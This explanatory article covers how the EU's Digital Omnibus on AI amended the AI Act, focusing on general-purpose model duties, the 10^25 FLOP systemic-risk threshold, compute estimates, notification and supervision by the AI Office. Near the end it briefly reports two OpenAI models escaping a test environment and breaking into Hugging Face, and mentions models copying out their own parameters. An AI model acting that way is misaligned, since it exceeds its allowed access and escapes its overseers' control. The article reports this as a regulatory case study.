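# General-purpose AI model rules in the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

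## General-purpose models, high-risk systems and the law that amended their rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also moved part of the supervision of AI products from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that already oversaw general-purpose AI models. It did not change the extra duties on the most capable of those models, known in the Act as models with systemic risk.

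A company that develops a general-purpose AI model therefore got no delay for the model itself, though it may have got one for products that it or its customers build. This is because the AI Act treats models and systems separately.

### Models and systems

A company might train a large language model, add a chat window, user accounts and some filters, and sell the result as a chatbot. It might also license the bare model to a recruitment firm, which uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The chatbot and the ranking tool are two AI systems built on one model, and the law treats all three separately.

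The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems in *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding articles. A model is an essential component of a system, but it becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *Article 3* defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs include both a ranked list of applicants and a chatbot's reply.

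The Act assigns duties by role, and one company can hold several roles. A provider develops a model or a system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether free or for payment. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The Act has no deployer role for a model on its own. The model company is therefore the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The recruitment firm is the provider of the ranking tool, and an employer that buys the tool and runs applications through it is a deployer. If the recruitment firm also runs the tool on vacancies it is filling for clients, it is both provider and deployer.

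A company that licenses its model to nobody and sells only a chatbot built on it must still follow the rules on models. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts that system on the market has also placed the model on the market, so the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. There is an exception for a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which seems to deny them that exception.

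### Which models the Act covers

General-purpose models are the only models the Act specifically regulates, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out. The Act imposes no duties on a model that can only forecast electricity demand, though it might impose some on a system built around that model.

Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission uses a proxy, which it describes in its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for model providers. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, abbreviated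 FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

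The recruitment firm might fine-tune the licensed model on a few million CVs. Under the same guidelines, this would make it the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, some thirty times the amount that marks a model as general-purpose. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, so the firm remains the provider of a system, and the company that trained the model keeps the duties for it.

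A smaller category of general-purpose models is classed as having systemic risk. These models have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard changes as the technology advances. The risk must be specific to those capabilities and able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure. Providers of models with systemic risk must meet the ordinary duties as well as those in Article 55, which cover evaluation,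 risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

### Which systems are high-risk

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A hiring tool built on a modest model can be high-risk, while a system for writing birthday poems is not, even if it uses the most powerful model on the market.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) restates the two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers a system that is either a product regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, provided that an outside body must also assess the product before sale. The omnibus narrowed this route slightly. A component that serves only convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would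 endanger health and safety.

The second route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes CV-sorting software for recruitment among these uses, along with exam scoring and credit scoring, so the ranking tool in the example falls under Annex III. A provider can still claim an exception under Article 6(3) by arguing that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document that assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database.

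The chatbot is harder to classify because it is meant to do almost anything. Under the Commission's draft, if a provider's instructions, terms of service and marketing present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A clause in the terms of service that forbids recruitment does not help a company whose advertisements show the chatbot sorting CVs. Read literally, the draft would classify as high-risk many chatbots whose sellers advertise them for everything. The text is a consultation draft and, like the guidelines on models, would not be binding even in final form. Still, it gives model companies a practical reason to consider the high-risk rules, which may at first seem to concern only other companies.

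### Two chapters, one product

The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by degree of risk, and the Council and the European Parliament added a separate chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act has 113 articles in thirteen chapters. Chapter II bans certain practices, Chapter III governs high-risk systems, and Chapter IV imposes transparency duties on certain other systems. Chatbot providers, for instance, must let people know that they are dealing with a machine. Chapter V contains the rules on general-purpose models, and most of the remaining chapters concern innovation, governance, market surveillance and penalties. Systems outside Chapters II to IV face no requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* put their share at 85%, an estimate from the time of the original proposal.

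Chapters III and V ask for different things from different people. Under Chapter III, the provider of a high-risk system needs, among other things, a risk management system, good data governance, logs and human oversight. Under Chapter V, the provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. (Free and open-source models can escape the first two of these, unless they pose systemic risk.)

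The company that trained the model inside the ranking tool is responsible for the model under Chapter V, and the recruitment firm is responsible for the tool as a whole under Chapter III. Neither can fulfil the other's duties. The model company can comply fully with Chapter V without showing that the tool treats applicants fairly, and careful testing by the recruitment firm does not supply the model's copyright policy.

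The firm still depends on the model company for information, because it can hardly manage the risks of a component whose limitations it does not know. Chapter V meets part of this need by requiring the model provider to hand over documentation on the model's capabilities, limitations and training data. Article 25(4), in Chapter III, goes further. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs in order to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reworded the article to expressly cover suppliers of AI models, and added breaches of it to the infringements that can lead to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tools are general-purpose models. The omnibus also postponed the part of Chapter III that contains this article. Until that part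 applies, the recruitment firm has Chapter V's documentation and whatever else it can get into its contract.

A customer can also change a system's legal status by changing its use. Suppose the model company has sold its chatbot with recruitment clearly excluded, and an employer sets it up to screen applicants anyway. Under Article 25, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, and the model company stops being the provider of that particular system. The original provider must cooperate with the new one by supplying documentation and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the system into a high-risk one.

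### Who supervised what before the omnibus

Under Article 88, the Commission alone supervised the rules on general-purpose models, and it gave the work to its AI Office. The two are legally the same body, because under Article 3 any reference in the Act to the AI Office means the Commission. Each member state's market surveillance authorities were mainly responsible for enforcing the rules on AI systems, with powers drawn from the EU's general law on product checks.

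In the example, the European Commission supervised the model and a national authority supervised the ranking tool. Because the same company had developed both the chatbot and the model underneath, Article 75(1) of the original Act let the AI Office monitor and supervise the chatbot as well, but it did not make that power exclusive. It was therefore not entirely clear who was to act first or what a national authority could still do, which was a drawback for a company selling in 27 countries. In recital 31 of the final law, the European Union gave coherence, clarity and effectiveness as its reasons for changing this division of powers.

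### How an omnibus becomes law

An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. This one amended the AI Act and two regulations on aviation safety and machinery. It was part of a wider package that included a second omnibus on data and cybersecurity. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, describes the package as an attempt to simplify the EU's digital rules. Much of an omnibus consists of editing instructions, such as "paragraph 6 is replaced by the following", which make little sense without the older text. Any text the instructions don't change remains in force. The systemic-risk duties in Article 55 therefore still apply, although no clause of the omnibus confirms them. In the whole of Chapter V, the omnibus replaces only one paragraph, Article 56(6), on codes of practice.

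The omnibus went through the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard way of making law. The Commission proposes a text, which can become law only if the Council, made up of national ministers, and the directly elected Parliament agree on identical wording. Each first works out its own amended version, known as its negotiating mandate. In Parliament, the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties drafted that version together, and the full chamber voted on it. Negotiators from the Council and Parliament then seek a compromise in talks known as trilogues, which the Commission also attends.

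If negotiators reach a compromise, the Council promises by letter to accept Parliament's position, provided that it matches the compromise. Parliament then adopts the compromise as its position and the Council approves it, which ends the procedure after the first of three possible readings. The omnibus was adopted this way. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the resolution that contains its first-reading vote, expressly replaced the amendments Parliament had adopted as its mandate less than three months earlier. Neither those amendments nor the Council's mandate has legal force now, but they are evidence of what each institution wanted and of which parts of the Commission's text neither tried to change.

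## What the Commission proposed in November 2025

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, COM(2025) 836, on 19 November 2025. It contains 33 numbered amendments to the AI Act and a handful to the EU's regulation on civil aviation. Most of the 33 concern high-risk systems, the bodies that certify them, or relief for smaller companies. Only number 16 amends Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. It rewrites part of Article 56(6), with the stated aim of removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU.

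### What would have changed for a model developer

Several amendments outside Chapter V would have affected a company that also sells a chatbot built on its own model. The table covers the provisions that matter most to that kind of company.

| Effect of the proposal | Provision | What it would have meant for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Article 56(6), codes of practice | The Commission could no longer make a code generally valid across the EU |
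| Changed | New Article 4a, sensitive data | The company could use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in a model |
| Changed | Article 75, supervision | The AI Office alone would supervise most systems the company builds on its own model |
| Changed | Article 57, sandboxes | The AI Office could let the company test those systems in a supervised EU-level scheme before sale |
| Changed | Article 4, AI literacy | The company would no longer have a duty to ensure that its staff understand AI |
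| Changed | Article 111, older systems | A chatbot on sale before 2 August 2026 would have until 2 February 2027 to mark its output as AI-generated |
| Changed | Article 113, start dates | The duties for high-risk systems would start later |
| Changed only indirectly | Article 25(4), agreements with suppliers | Same text, but a later start, because it belongs to the postponed part of Chapter III |
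| Changed only indirectly | Articles 5 and 50(1), banned practices and telling users that they face a machine | Same duties, but the AI Office alone would enforce them for a chatbot built on the company's own model |
| Untouched | Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII | The definition of systemic risk, the 10^25 threshold and the procedure for designating models |
| Untouched | Articles 53 and 54, Annexes XI and XII | The ordinary duties of model providers, including documentation and copyright |
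| Untouched | Article 55 | The systemic-risk duties |
| Untouched | Articles 88 to 94 | The Commission's powers to supervise models |
| Untouched | Article 101 | Fines for model providers |
| Untouched | Article 112 | The schedule for reviewing the Act |

The proposal mentions a few of the articles it leaves unchanged, but only as cross-references. The new wording of Article 56(6) cites Articles 53 and 55 as the duties that a code of practice has to cover. Article 112 appears in a list of the articles that apply to AI in certain regulated products. One amendment adds a paragraph to Article 53 of the aviation regulation, not Article 53 of the AI Act. The amendments do not mention Articles 51, 52, 54, 88 to 94 or 101, or Annexes XI to XIII.

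Article 4a is the change outside Chapter V that concerns models most directly. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a would extend the exception to providers and deployers of other systems and of models. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's review of the proposal, gives the example of checking whether a screening model ranks CVs differently according to applicants' names. The review also notes that the standard for using the data would drop from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Companies would still have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias.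 The exception would be useful to model developers, but it would not reduce any duty in Chapter V.

The relief for smaller companies also did little for model providers. The Commission proposed extending several privileges of small and medium-sized enterprises to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category. One is a lower ceiling on fines, but the new wording covers only fines under Article 99. Fines for model providers come under Article 101, which the Commission left unchanged. A small mid-cap could therefore have claimed the lower ceiling for a fault in its chatbot but not for a fault in the underlying model.

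### The Commission's reasons

The Commission mainly argued that companies would lack what they needed to comply with the high-risk rules by August 2026. In May 2023 it had asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for technical standards on those rules. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, and in some cases it can then assess its own system instead of paying an outside body. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanying the proposal notes that the two organisations missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Many member states had also missed their deadline, earlier that month, for naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, so some companies might have had to wait for a certifying body or look for one in another country.

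Neither problem had much to do with general-purpose models. The late standards were for high-risk systems, and the AI Office, rather than 27 national authorities, supervised the models. The duties for model providers had applied since 2 August 2025, and a code of practice already existed to help them comply. The Commission did not explicitly say why it left those duties unchanged, but its case for delaying the high-risk rules would have been hard to extend to them.

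The Commission was, however, willing to undo rules already in force when it found the complaints about them convincing. The AI literacy duty had applied to companies since February 2025, and the Commission proposed to replace it with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage literacy. Businesses had complained that nobody could tell what a "sufficient" level of literacy was. The Commission agreed that a single rule for every company did not work, and that it cost smaller ones too much. Its silence on the model duties therefore looks more like a choice.

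### Who answered, and what they would save

The Commission counted 718 responses to its first round of consultations, in spring 2025. That total covers three consultations, on AI strategy, cybersecurity law and data strategy, so many respondents may have said little about the AI Act. A call for evidence on the whole digital package followed in the autumn and drew 513 responses, or 512 according to the staff document. The Commission also received written answers from 106 small and medium-sized firms through a separate panel.

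Business associations sent 35.9% of the responses to the call for evidence and companies sent 27.2%, compared with 9.4% from non-governmental organisations. Most of the debate on AI was about the timetable for high-risk rules. Companies developing AI had raised similar concerns in the spring consultation on AI strategy, where 62 of their replies named missing standards, guidance and other tools as the main obstacle to implementing the Act, and 52 named uncertainty about which rules applied to them.

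The Commission estimated that the proposal would save between EUR 297.2 million and EUR 433.2 million a year. The change to AI literacy accounts for EUR 222.75 million of this, over half of even the higher figure. To calculate that amount, the Commission took the 1.65 million EU companies with ten or more employees, assumed from survey data that 13.5% of them use AI, and multiplied the result by EUR 1,000, a rough guess at the average extra cost per company. It arrived at the EUR 1,000 by scaling down the answers to a survey in which large companies were over-represented.

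Most of the rest comes from postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission had earlier put the yearly cost of complying with them at EUR 100 million to 500 million, plus about EUR 100 million for verification. It now estimated that a lack of standards would raise these costs by 34%, and that waiting for the standards would therefore save EUR 68 million to 204 million. The 34% is based on the same survey of 44 respondents, all from companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. Some could not give a figure, so the total is better read as an order of magnitude than as a forecast.

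The only item in the estimate connected with general-purpose models is the EUR 3.7 million that national authorities would save if the AI Office took over supervising systems built on them. No part of the estimate comes from easing a duty on the models themselves.

### Whether the changes were only technical

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study it normally uses to compare the likely effects of policy options. It described the amendments as "technical in nature" and as a way to implement rules that politicians had already agreed. It saw no options that it could meaningfully test and compare.

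Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, found that the proposal kept the Act's risk categories and the substantive obligations on systems, and changed only timing, procedure and coordination between institutions. Some amendments are clearly technical, such as a new annex of codes for describing what a certifying body is competent to assess, with separate codes for systems built on general-purpose models and for AI agents.

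The proposed transfer of supervision would change who can investigate and fine a chatbot's provider, but not what the chatbot has to do. The AI Office already has power over systems built on a provider's own model. That power would become exclusive, except for systems related to products such as medical devices. The office would also take over supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission expected these changes to bring at least 230 systems under the office's supervision, plus up to 100 more embedded in platforms, and asked for extra staff to handle them.

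Although the Commission had ruled out comparing policy options, the staff document also compares two of them, supervision by the AI Office and supervision by 27 national authorities. It compares only how many people each would need and leaves out, for example, whether a national authority would respond faster to a complaint from its own country. Politicians had not simply agreed on the matter either. According to a footnote in the document, Parliament had strongly requested more central supervision when it negotiated the original Act, but the final text had not gone as far as the proposal now did.

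National governments treated the transfer as more than a technicality. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for a Council meeting on 15 December 2025, answered delegations' questions about whether the AI Office would be independent enough for its new role and whether it would become a separate agency. The Commission replied that the office would stay inside the Commission. It would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so it would not have to meet the same independence requirements. Whether part of the EU's executive should hold such powers is a question of institutional design, and an impact assessment could have set out the alternatives. The Commission's claim therefore holds for much of the proposal, but not for the change in supervision that matters most to model developers.

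### What companies and governments had asked for

In an open letter of 3 July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French model developer Mistral AI, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, including the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called in June for a pause of the Act. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause on 4 July, and the model duties took effect on 2 August as planned.

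Requests for a pause on the high-risk rules continued, and the proposal largely granted them. The requests about models became narrower. According to the staff document, several large businesses and associations, especially non-European ones, used the autumn call for evidence to ask the Commission to revise the threshold for systemic risk and to seek closer alignment with international standards. The threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations, so it captures more models over time as developers use more computation with each generation. A higher threshold would exempt some models from the systemic-risk duties.

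Respondents also disagreed about copyright. Publishers and media representatives warned the Commission not to use simplification to weaken the Act's copyright principles, while part of the technology industry wanted to change how those rules apply to conduct outside the EU. The Commission left the copyright provisions unchanged. Many respondents also asked for wider permission to use sensitive data in training and testing, which Article 4a partly provides.

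Some who found the Act difficult did not want less regulation of models. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview study from October 2025, found that companies and other stakeholders viewed the Act broadly positively and valued a common European framework. Interviewed companies working on high-risk systems also reported trouble getting the information they needed for compliance, particularly when they used open-source models. Looser documentation duties for model providers would presumably have made this problem worse.

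Many member states asked for more supervision by the AI Office. They told the Commission that they lacked money and staff for the work and were competing with private employers for the few people with the right skills. Businesses also complained about having to deal with different authorities in different countries. This shared support from governments and companies probably explains why the proposal transferred supervision but did not revise the threshold, a change requested mainly by large firms. The news site PYMNTS reported that the Trump administration had criticised the AI Act and pressed the Commission in trade talks to remove rules that it considered too restrictive for American companies.

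### The leaked drafts

Drafts of the proposal began to circulate about two weeks before publication, and some coverage suggested that model developers would get more time. PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*, reported a planned grace period for providers of "generative AI models" already on the market, so that they could adapt without disrupting it. The grace period almost certainly concerned Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative AI *systems* to mark their output in a machine-detectable form, rather than Chapter V. The published proposal uses nearly the same words to justify extra time under Article 50(2).

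*EU's 'Digital Omnibus on AI' points to pragmatic fixes* (2025), published by the law firm CMS on 10 November, reported that the draft gave systems already on sale a one-year grace period for adding machine-readable watermarks, with penalties starting on 2 August 2027. The Commission then halved the grace period, and its published proposal set the deadline at 2 February 2027. It kept other parts of the draft, including a larger role for the AI Office and the extension of small-company privileges to small mid-caps.

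### First reactions

CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a press release issued on the day the proposal was published by the European arm of a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems. But it regretted that the Commission had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk or fixed what CCIA Europe saw as a conflict between the Act's copyright provisions and international principles. The Commission can also change the threshold without the omnibus, because Article 51 already allows it to do so through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and Parliament or the Council can block.

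Two months later, CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left both points, the threshold and copyright, out of its eight recommendations. The association asked for fixed dates for the high-risk rules, a longer grace period for marking AI output, and a choice of assessors so that companies would not have to wait for the AI Office to approve a system. It welcomed the transfer of supervision, with some conditions. The association may still have held its earlier views on models. It wanted the new dates settled well before August 2026 and urged Parliament and the Council to stick to targeted improvements. A dispute over systemic risk would have made a quick agreement less likely.

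Civil society groups objected mainly to other parts of the proposal. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, warned that the package could weaken oversight and transparency and delay the high-risk rules without a clear timeline, according to *European Commission AI Act simplification package*, a notice from EPR, a network of disability-service providers. The timeline was only partly unclear. The proposal set final dates in December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission could have brought the rules into force earlier by declaring that enough support was available. During the consultations, non-governmental organisations had mostly urged the Commission not to lower existing protections. The proposal did not lower them in the duties for general-purpose models, so these organisations had little to object to in that part.

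## The duties on models with systemic risk that stayed the same

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act determine which general-purpose models have systemic risk and what their providers must do about it. The omnibus amended none of them. A company that plans a very large training run still estimates the computation, notifies the Commission, contests the classification if it has grounds to, and takes on the duties in Article 55 on top of the ordinary ones in Article 53.

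### How Article 51 classifies a model

Article 51 covers models with high-impact capabilities and models that the Commission designates. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption uses computation because capabilities are hard to measure, particularly before a model exists. The provider has the burden of rebutting the presumption.

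A model can also have high-impact capabilities below that figure, and it then belongs in the category without any decision by the Commission. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only the computation threshold and a related threshold for modified models trigger notification until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. A company with an unusually efficient frontier model could therefore be subject to the systemic-risk duties without having to notify the Commission.

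The Commission can deal with such a case by designating the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns), the size and quality of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results, including how autonomously the model can act. The model's reach also counts, and its impact on the EU market is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly modest model because many European companies depend on it.

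Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold, or to add benchmarks and indicators, when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. This wording is closer to a duty than an option, although the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary.

The omnibus rewrote Article 97, which governs delegated acts under the whole AI Act, to add new powers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) repeats the older powers in the new wording, including those to change the threshold, the Annex XIII criteria and the annexes on documentation. These powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke them at any time or block an individual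 act within three months, a period either can extend to six.

### Estimating the computation

Suppose the model company from the earlier example plans a successor with 300 billion parameters and intends to train it on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token, the Commission's guidelines offer a simple approximation:

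C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects how training works. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For the planned model, this gives:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

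The model would exceed the threshold by a factor of 2.7. Trained on the same amount of data, any dense model with more than about 111 billion parameters would exceed it. The formula would overstate the number of operations for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its provider would need to count them more closely.

The company can also estimate training compute from its hardware. The guidelines' other formula multiplies the number of processors by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In its calculations, the European Commission assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and reaches 50% of it. On those assumptions, 10,000 of these chips would need about 63 days to train the planned model.

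Providers generally have to count toward the threshold all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, not just the main training run. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the provider discards. It doesn't include evaluations, failed experiments, or the training of a larger "parent" model used to teach a smaller one (distillation).

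These rules can matter when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose the company also trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. But 300 billion of those tokens are private synthetic text, the best tenth of 3 trillion tokens generated by the company's larger model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating all 3 trillion adds 2 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the smaller model over the threshold as well.

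The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. A model with a reported figure of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have taken as much as 1.2 × 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must still monitor computation during training and afterwards.

### Notification within two weeks

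Under Article 52(1), a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. Companies allocate processors to a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the run starts. If the model company settles its training plan on 1 March, it has to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training begins in May. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, here 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the company calculated it.

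An updated version of the model would normally not need a new notification. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same main training run as one model, including fine-tuned versions released later. The provider must still keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date as the model changes.

If the company fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out, and the duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition. The failure can also lead to a fine. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII and the provider had no reason to expect it, the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider. Any provider designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models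 with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### Contesting the classification

Under Article 52(2), a provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated".

The more promising argument is that the model will not be among the most advanced. By definition, only a model with high-impact capabilities can have systemic risk. The company submits this argument with its notification, so it may have to make it before the model exists, using forecasts of benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe features such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and considers how far the computation exceeds the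 threshold. The company's larger model, at 2.7 times the threshold, would start with a weaker case than the smaller one, at 1.1 times.

It is much harder to argue that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The provider can, however, count the safeguards towards its duties under Article 55.

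Those duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Before rejecting them, it has to send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a company with a good case could have to comply for some time. Acceptance isn't necessarily permanent, because the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

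### What the company does, produces and sends

The company's arguments fail, or it makes none, and it releases the larger model in the EU. The table shows what it must produce under Articles 53 and 55 and who receives each item.

| Duty | What the company produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | Records of evaluations and adversarial tests, which go into the technical documentation | The AI Office, on request |
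| Risk assessment and mitigation, Article 55(1)(b) | No specific document | Article 55 names no recipient, but the AI Office expects providers to report proactively |
| Serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | A record of each incident and of possible corrective measures | The AI Office, without undue delay, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | No specific document | Article 55 names no recipient |
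| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | A description of the model, its training and its testing | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for downstream companies, Article 53(1)(b) | An account of the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that intend to build the model into their systems |
| Copyright, Article 53(1)(c) | A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Article 53 names no recipient |
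| Training content, Article 53(1)(d) | A summary based on the AI Office's template | The public |

Providers and the AI Office also talk outside these channels. Since 2025, the office has received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them on how they assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's AI Act service desk. The office regards these dialogues as a "first tool of choice", even though it has been able to use its enforcement powers since August 2026.

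The company has to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully, for instance by tricking it into explaining how to make a weapon. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to describe the evaluation strategy and results in detail, along with any internal or external adversarial testing. It isn't always clear which protocols are standard. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that the field of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent at first. It planned to take this into account in enforcement.

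The company must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that arise from the model's development, release or use. The European Commission's examples include risks to fundamental rights, risks to safety and loss of control over the model. Under its guidelines, companies should do this work continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions, such as a release. Measures must be effective and proportionate to the risks. Companies that follow the code of practice must also decide who is responsible internally for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains this task in detail.

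When this work must begin is less certain, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question. Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with the main training run, and the risk duties apply from then on. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the whole Act until the model is on the market. The Commission can point out that Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, and that Article 52 requires notification before training is finished. One way to reconcile these provisions is that a company has no duties for a model it never releases, but if it releases one, it must be able to show that it managed the risks during training.

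Incident reporting raises a similar problem because the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The definition covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission applies the same list to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including theft of the model's parameters and cases in which the model copies them out itself. Article 55 requires the company to report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. For high-risk systems, Article 73 sets a general limit of 15 days and shorter limits for the most serious cases.

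A recent case shows why these definitions matter. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai). He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint does not establish that OpenAI broke a reporting rule. The Commission's description of cybersecurity breaches seems to cover mainly attacks on a model, and it is less clear whether it includes attacks by a model. Article 2(8) might also matter if the models were not yet on the market.

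The cybersecurity duty covers the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Recital 115 refers to dangers such as leaks, unauthorised access and theft of the model. A company that rents its computing power will presumably need suitable guarantees from the data centre's operator. The Act requires an "adequate" level of protection but doesn't specify technical measures.

Under the ordinary duties in Article 53, the technical documentation must include the amount of computation used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption. The copyright policy must cover how the company identifies and respects the wishes of rightsholders who have reserved their works from text and data mining. Article 54 also requires a company based outside the EU to appoint, before release, a representative in the EU who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years.

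### The text before and after 27 July 2026

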